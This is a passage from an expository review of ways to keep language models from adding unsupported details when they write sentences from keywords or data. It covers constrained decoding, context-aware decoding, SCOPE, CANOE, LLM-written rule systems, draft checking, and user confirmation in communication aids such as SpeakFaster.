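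*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that every keyword appears in the sentence. It uses an automaton to track which keywords have appeared, and blocks any word that would leave too little room for the rest. With the same GPT-2 model, TRIDENT scored 49.5 on BLEU-4, compared with 34.0 for an earlier method with the same guarantee. It did worse on SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in a sentence with those in human-written ones, scoring 29.7 against the earlier method's 32.2.

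The guarantee matters less for newer models. Collura and colleagues also tested a harder version of CommonGen, in which the keywords had to appear in a given order. With only a prompt, GPT-4o met this requirement 73.9% of the time, and o1, a reasoning model from 2024, met it 99.8% of the time.

### Why this doesn't keep other content out

Writing "gold" doesn't make "president" less likely to appear later, so looking ahead hardly affects the probability of "gold". Once all five keywords are in the sentence, the second factor in the formula is 1 for every possible next word, and the model's own probabilities determine the rest. The model can then add "of the rowing club in 1948".

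TRIDENT's automaton treats every word that isn't a keyword as "noMatch" and accepts it, because a sensible sentence needs other words. Collura and colleagues' example of a valid sentence for the keywords "dog, frisbee, catch, throw" contains two elaborations: the dog chases the frisbee eagerly, and its owner threw it.

A stricter automaton could allow only the words in the cues and common function words such as "of" and "the". This would exclude "gold" and "1948", but also harmless rewordings. It would still accept "She never won a medal but later served as president of the rowing club", which contains only function words and forms of the cue words. Neither group tested this restriction.

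Guaranteed coverage can also do harm when some cues are wrong. In the EEG captioning system SENSE, it would force all fifteen decoded words into a caption where most of them don't belong.

### Weakening the language prior

Context-aware decoding, a method from 2023, tries to make the evidence count for more. For each word, the program runs the model once with the evidence and once without it, then combines the two scores:

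adjusted score = (1 + α) × logit with evidence − α × logit without evidence

A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting its scores into probabilities. Log probabilities work equally well here, because they differ from the logits by the same constant for every word. α sets the strength of the adjustment. The table shows an invented example of choosing the word after "She won a", with α = 1.

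| Next word | Probability with evidence | Probability without evidence | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 0.60 (log −0.511) | 0.30 (log −1.204) | 2 × (−0.511) + 1.204 = 0.182 |
| medal | 0.40 (log −0.916) | 0.10 (log −2.303) | 2 × (−0.916) + 2.303 = 0.471 |

The adjustment turns a three-to-two lead for "gold" into a four-to-three lead for "medal", because the evidence made "medal" four times as likely but "gold" only twice as likely. The sentence can then continue without naming a metal.

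In terms of Bayes' rule, the method raises the fit to the cues to the power 1 + α and leaves the prior unchanged, so it can't help when the cues fit two words equally well. In the earlier example, the odds of "gold" over "silver" are four to one with or without the cues, so the adjusted odds are 4^(1+α) / 4^α, which is still four to one.

The method can make the model more likely to copy an unsupported detail from a retrieved example. Suppose "1948" is 20 times as likely as "1956" with the example in the input, and equally likely without it. With α = 1, the method raises the odds to 400 to one. A developer could prevent this by including the example in both runs and removing only the keywords and facts from the second. The odds for 1948 would then stay at 20 to one, so the model would still probably copy the year.

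Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, found little benefit from context-aware decoding when the input was structured data. GPT-4 rated Llama-2-7B's outputs with and without the method equally faithful for 82% of WebNLG inputs, preferring the output with the method for 8.7% and the ordinary output for 9.2%. The method did better on summaries of medical articles, where GPT-4 preferred it by 54% to 34%. Duong and colleagues suspect that methods designed for summarization fall short on structured data because the model needs more adaptation to the task. The method also roughly doubles the computation because it runs the model twice.

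### Training on deliberately unfaithful text

SCOPE, the method that Duong and colleagues propose, also runs a model without the evidence, but uses it to create bad examples for training.

1. A model trains in the ordinary way on half of the available pairs of data and text.
2. For each pair in the other half, a program writes a corrupted text. At each step, it takes the next piece of a word either from the trained model, which has the data, or from the original model, which has only the text so far.
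3. The trained model then learns to prefer the human-written text to the corrupted one.

For the rowing-club input, the original model might add "in 1948" or "of the national bank", and the trained model would continue from there. The resulting text would be fluent and mostly on topic but partly unsupported, like a real elaboration.

The last step minimizes this penalty:

penalty = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

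Here p is the probability the model now gives a text, and p₀ is the probability it gave that text before this step. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. At the start the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and the model doubles the probability of the good text and halves the probability of the bad one, the penalty falls to 0.22.

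The amount of corruption matters. If the bad text is too similar to the good text, the model lowers the probability of both and starts to repeat itself. If it is obviously wrong, the model learns little from it. The best results came from taking 40% to 60% of the pieces from the original model.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. The entailment score is the two-way test that Dušek and Kasner developed, scaled from 0 to 100.

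| Input | Entailment, ordinary training | Entailment, context-aware decoding | Entailment, SCOPE | BLEU, ordinary training | BLEU, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG triples | 79.4 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Restaurant data | 92.6 | 92.7 | 94.6 | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia tables | 46.4 | 46.3 | 51.9 | not available | not available |
| Questions about tables | 39.1 | 39.7 | 43.0 | 39.7 | 39.0 |

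These gains don't necessarily mean fewer additions, because the entailment score takes the lowest result from the tests for additions and omissions and can rise when the model leaves out less. On WebNLG, PARENT recall, which measures the share of the data that appears in the text, rose from 79.2 to 86.0. With the larger Llama-2-13B, SCOPE lowered the entailment score for restaurant data from 93.4 to 91.6.

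The human comparison is better evidence about added details. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of descriptions of Wikipedia tables and were told to count extra details against a description even if they were true. They preferred SCOPE's description in 50 pairs and the ordinary model's in 19, and rated the other 56 pairs equal.

SCOPE treats the human-written texts as good examples, so the model still learns from any unsupported content in them. Trimming it first, as in GraphNarrative, might therefore work well with SCOPE.

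### Rewards for using the context

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CANOE, a method intended to work across many tasks. GPT-4o turns triples from the database Wikidata into passages and questions, and the object of each triple is the known answer. In some passages, the object is deliberately wrong, so the model has to follow the passage and ignore what it learned earlier. Other questions require several steps of reasoning or come with irrelevant passages mixed in.

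The model writes a long answer and a short one for each of 10,000 such questions. It then trains by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. A correct short answer and the right format each earn a point. The program then gives the model the long answer in place of the passage, and the long answer earns a point if the model can still find the correct short answer.

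With CANOE, the average score of Llama-3-8B across 11 test sets rose from 47.7 to 70.3. According to an automatic checker, the share of longer texts in which every statement had support also rose, from 64.2% to 74.4% for news summaries and from 58.5% to 64.9% for detailed answers to questions. None of the 11 test sets involves generation from data, so it's unclear how much CANOE would help there.

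Like coverage, the reward for long answers checks only whether one fact is present, so it would not by itself discourage elaboration. If the question is which country Super Mario comes from, "Super Mario originated from Japan" earns the point. So would a sentence that added a wrong year, because the model could still find "Japan" in it. Training on passages that contradict the model's memory may explain some of the improvement in longer texts, since removing those passages lowered the scores.

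Rewards can also make the writing worse. When Si and colleagues rewarded only the short answers, the model copied fragments of its input even when the task called for full sentences. The average quality rating for longer texts fell from 64.3 before any training to 23.5. In keyword-to-sentence generation, a model with a similar reward might simply repeat the keywords.

Si and colleagues also tested SCOPE, training it only on news summaries. It raised the share of fully supported texts by 6.1 percentage points for news summaries, 3.2 for simplified texts and 1.3 for detailed answers. Training on one kind of text seems to help less with others, so a developer who wants faithful sentences from keywords would probably need to train on that task.

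### Replacing the model with rules

A program made of fixed rules can't mention a gold medal that isn't in its input unless somebody has written "gold" into a rule. Such programs used to take a lot of work to write. Lango and Dušek (2025) had language models write them in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*.

One model designs the program, and another writes its functions in Python. A third writes test inputs until at least three cover each relation. After each run, a model judges whether every text states all the triples and nothing else. If any test fails, another model diagnoses the fault and sends the program back for repair or redesign. The finished program runs without a language model.

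Six experts checked the outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs. The table shows how many outputs had each fault, for a program that GPT-4.1 wrote and for two language models that wrote the texts directly.

| Outputs with this fault, out of 100 | Rules | Llama 3.3 (prompted) | BART (trained on WebNLG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucination (an unsupported fact) | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Minor hallucination (such as a misspelled name) | 0 | 7 | 22 |
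| Omission | 6 | 6 | 25 |
| Awkward or ungrammatical text | 19 | 22 | 20 |
| Repetition | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 4%. The difference between 0 and 5 could be due to chance, but the difference from BART is too large for that. On these inputs, the rules did not reduce fluency or coverage compared with Llama.

The programs wrote less fluently than Llama on unfamiliar data. A model judge rated 73% of their texts grammatical for a new set of true facts, compared with 98% of Llama's. For triples with swapped names, the figures were 52% and 82%. Some programs failed because dates in the new data were in a different format. Llama 3.3 was also the judge, so it may have favored its own wording.

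When the names were swapped, the same judge found unsupported facts in 6.9% of the program's texts and 20.9% of Llama's. But for invented people and places, slightly more of the program's texts had them (3.6% against 1.8%). The rules may help most when the input contradicts what the language model learned in training, because the program has no facts beyond the input.

Rules also make errors easier to trace. Two software engineers, given a word in the output, found the line of code responsible in about 10 seconds on average. Most omissions took less than five minutes to repair. A repair corrects every later output that uses the same rule, but a bad rule repeats its error every time it is used.

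An earlier system shows that the faithfulness of rules depends on the texts they are based on. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had Llama 3 write rules to reproduce the human-written texts in WebNLG, and accepted a rule if its output nearly matched the original. They added many more rules based on texts that the model had invented. Major hallucinations appeared in 13% of the outputs, compared with 7% when Llama 3 wrote the texts directly. The researchers suspect errors in the invented texts and in the rules themselves. The later system used no human-written texts as models, so it couldn't pick up unsupported details from them, although GPT-4.1 may also have been better at writing rules.

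### Why rules don't work for loose keywords

A rule can turn (person, member of, rowing club) into "The person is a member of the rowing club" because the triple specifies the relation and its direction, though not whether the verb should be "is" or "was". The keywords "win, medal, later, serve, president" don't specify any relations. A programmer writing a rule for them would have to decide in advance who won, who served and whether the president was the same person. These choices would be as unsupported by the keywords as the language model's.

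Writing a rule for each combination of keywords is also impractical. A list of 100 keywords contains about 75 million sets of five, and each set fits several arrangements of people and events. Lango and Dušek's programs work on new inputs only if those inputs use the relations the programs were built for.

A combined system could have a language model propose triples, such as (person, won, medal) and (person, president of, rowing club). The user could reject the second, and a rule-based program would write a sentence from the rest. The triples would still be guesses, but each would be a separate statement instead of a small word like "of" inside a fluent sentence. The user would have to make an extra decision for each triple.

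### Checking a draft and revising it

A developer who wants to keep the language model can let it write freely and then remove the unsupported parts. A checker would first list the claims in a sentence such as "She won a gold medal in 1948 and later served as president of the rowing club".

| Claim | Support in the cues | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Someone won a medal | Keywords, on the ordinary reading | Keep |
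| The person is a woman | None | Replace "she" |
| The medal was gold | None | Delete "gold" |
| The win was in 1948 | None, because the year comes from the example | Delete "in 1948" |
| The person later served as president | Keywords, on the ordinary reading | Keep |
| The presidency was at the rowing club | None, because the triple gives only membership | Change to membership |

The result is "A member of the rowing club won a medal and later served as president." It is less informative than the draft, but every remaining claim follows from the ordinary reading of the cues.

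Deleting words is safer than rewriting the sentence, because a model can add something new when it rewrites. But deletion can also change the meaning. Removing "never" from "She never won a medal" would reverse it.

The checker is the weak point because it can miss unsupported content. If a system had revised only the Nemotron outputs that Priyanka and colleagues' DeepSeek judge flagged, at least eight of the nine outputs that contained elaborations would have kept their unsupported content.

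Simple software could flag every number, name or other content word that has no match in the keywords or triple, and a person or a larger model could then decide whether each one is a harmless rewording. This would catch "gold" and "1948" but miss "she" and the wrong link between the presidency and the club.

Lango and Dušek's loop of writing, testing and repairing suggests that checking can work, although they didn't measure the effect of checking separately. Their checker could miss a fault in one test and still find it in another that used the same rule, whereas a system that revises each sentence separately has to find each unsupported addition when it occurs.

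### Letting the speaker choose

The user of a communication aid knows the intended sentence, and can reject an addition that no automatic checker would notice. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues built SpeakFaster for people with severe motor impairments (*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, 2023). The user types the first letter of every word, and a language model called KeywordAE offers five full sentences. If none is right, the user can spell out some of the words, replace a single wrong word or type the whole sentence.

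The initials of a sentence's words fix their number and order, which prevents many additions. "She won a medal and later served as president" becomes "swamalsap". Changing "She" to "He" would require an *h*, adding "gold" would require a *g*, and adding "of the rowing club" would require four more letters. The model can still get a word wrong, for example by writing "principal" instead of "president". The nine letters can carry up to 42 bits if all letters are equally likely, more than the 33 bits in five words from a list of 100.

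In a test with short dialogues, a model received the previous remark and the initial of each word in the intended sentence. That sentence was among the model's five suggestions about three-quarters of the time, and 93.1% of the time when five of the words were also spelled out. So even five exact keywords in the right order, the initials of the other words and the previous remark didn't always identify a sentence of ten words or fewer. These results are from 2023, and current models may do better.

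When users typed only initials, the suggestions included the intended sentence about two-thirds of the time with the earlier remarks in the conversation, and about half as often without them. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2022) found that one previous remark more than doubled the accuracy of an earlier version of the system. A question such as "Would you like to sit down?" helps because it changes which replies are likely. But to use it, the aid has to record what other people say, which they may not want.

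User control kept errors low in the 2023 study, in which 19 people without impairments typed set sentences by hand. In the final text, 2.5% to 2.9% of words were wrong with SpeakFaster and 1.6% to 4.0% with an ordinary predictive keyboard, depending on how they typed. The difference between the systems was not statistically significant. However, the intended text was on the screen, so errors were easier to notice than in spontaneous conversation.

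KWickChat gives its users less control over wording, because they enter keywords without initials for the other words. Its developers reported that it saved 77% of keystrokes with a word error rate threshold of 0.65. The word error rate is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to produce the intended sentence, divided by that sentence's length. Adding "of the rowing club" to the nine-word sentence about the medal gives an error rate of 4/9, or 0.44, which is within the threshold. A user might accept such a sentence to save keystrokes, even though it makes a claim she didn't intend.

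### What confirmation costs the user

Reading suggestions takes time. One eye-gaze typist with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, needed about 13 seconds to choose among SpeakFaster's sentences when copying set text and 21 seconds when composing his own, compared with about 4 or 5 seconds for a single keystroke. He still copied set text faster overall, at 6.5 words per minute against 4.1 without SpeakFaster. For his own text, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. People who typed by hand saved many keystrokes but gained no speed overall. Replacing one wrong word took the eye-gaze typist less time than choosing a new sentence, so it helps to let users correct a nearly right suggestion.

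Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's Complicated* that users may accept a sentence that is close enough but not quite right because editing it takes too much effort. They also expect tired users to accept longer predictions more often. A system that learns from accepted sentences could therefore learn to offer more elaborations to people who are too tired to remove them. Frisch and colleagues suggest that users review their logs later and rate how accurate the sentences were and how much control they had.

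Control also affects how other people treat the speaker, because listeners may not take a message as the user's own if they think the AI is choosing it. Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024), in *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, cite earlier research in which users were enthusiastic about language models but worried about losing autonomy. All 12 autistic adults they interviewed wanted to be able to type at least some of the time. One valued a slower method that uses symbols because "it forces me to slow down and think about what I'm trying to say," a benefit this person would have lost with a system that removed the effort.

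Confirmation is harder with a brain decoder, because the user's "yes" may itself be a decoding error. Suppose 30% of suggested sentences are right, and the decoder reads yes-or-no answers correctly 90% of the time. The probability that a sentence is right after a decoded "yes" is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

About one in five confirmed sentences would still be wrong. A second, independent "yes" would raise the probability that a sentence is correct to 0.97, but the user would have to answer again.

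### Asking, marking guesses or not writing a sentence

A system can also ask the user about a gap before filling it. With one question, it could have found out whether the woman who entered "employee, date, theater" wanted to ask the employee something or ask about the employee. Her answer would have ruled out the suggestion about the employee's work schedule.

Questions are worth asking only about details that the message needs. The gender, metal and year in the rowing-club sentence amount to nearly eight bits of uncertainty, so settling all three would take about eight yes-or-no questions, and the model can avoid asking them by leaving those details out. "President of what?" is a better question, because the model is likely to guess the organization and a wrong guess would change the message considerably.

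If nobody can answer, the system can mark its guesses. Editors of damaged inscriptions put restored letters in brackets, and a restored news article could bracket the words the model supplied. Software can find these words by comparing the output with the cues, without relying on the model's confidence, but it would miss an unsupported link between two supported words. Brackets also make a sentence harder to read, and they don't work in speech, so a communication aid would have to show them to the user before speaking.

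Sometimes the best choice is not to write a sentence. Kalai and colleagues propose a threshold for answering questions, and a system could use the same threshold to decide how many keywords to include. If each decoded keyword has an independent 80% chance of being correct, all five are correct only 33% of the time, while any given three are all correct 51% of the time. With a threshold of one half, the system should use at most three keywords, and fewer if it might also connect them incorrectly.

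The system could also display the keywords without joining them. "Medal, president, rowing club" is less fluent than a sentence, but it leaves open whether the person led the club. A carer could ask how the words are connected, or guess and check with the person. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether people who depend on decoders or communication aids would prefer this to a fluent sentence that may be wrong.
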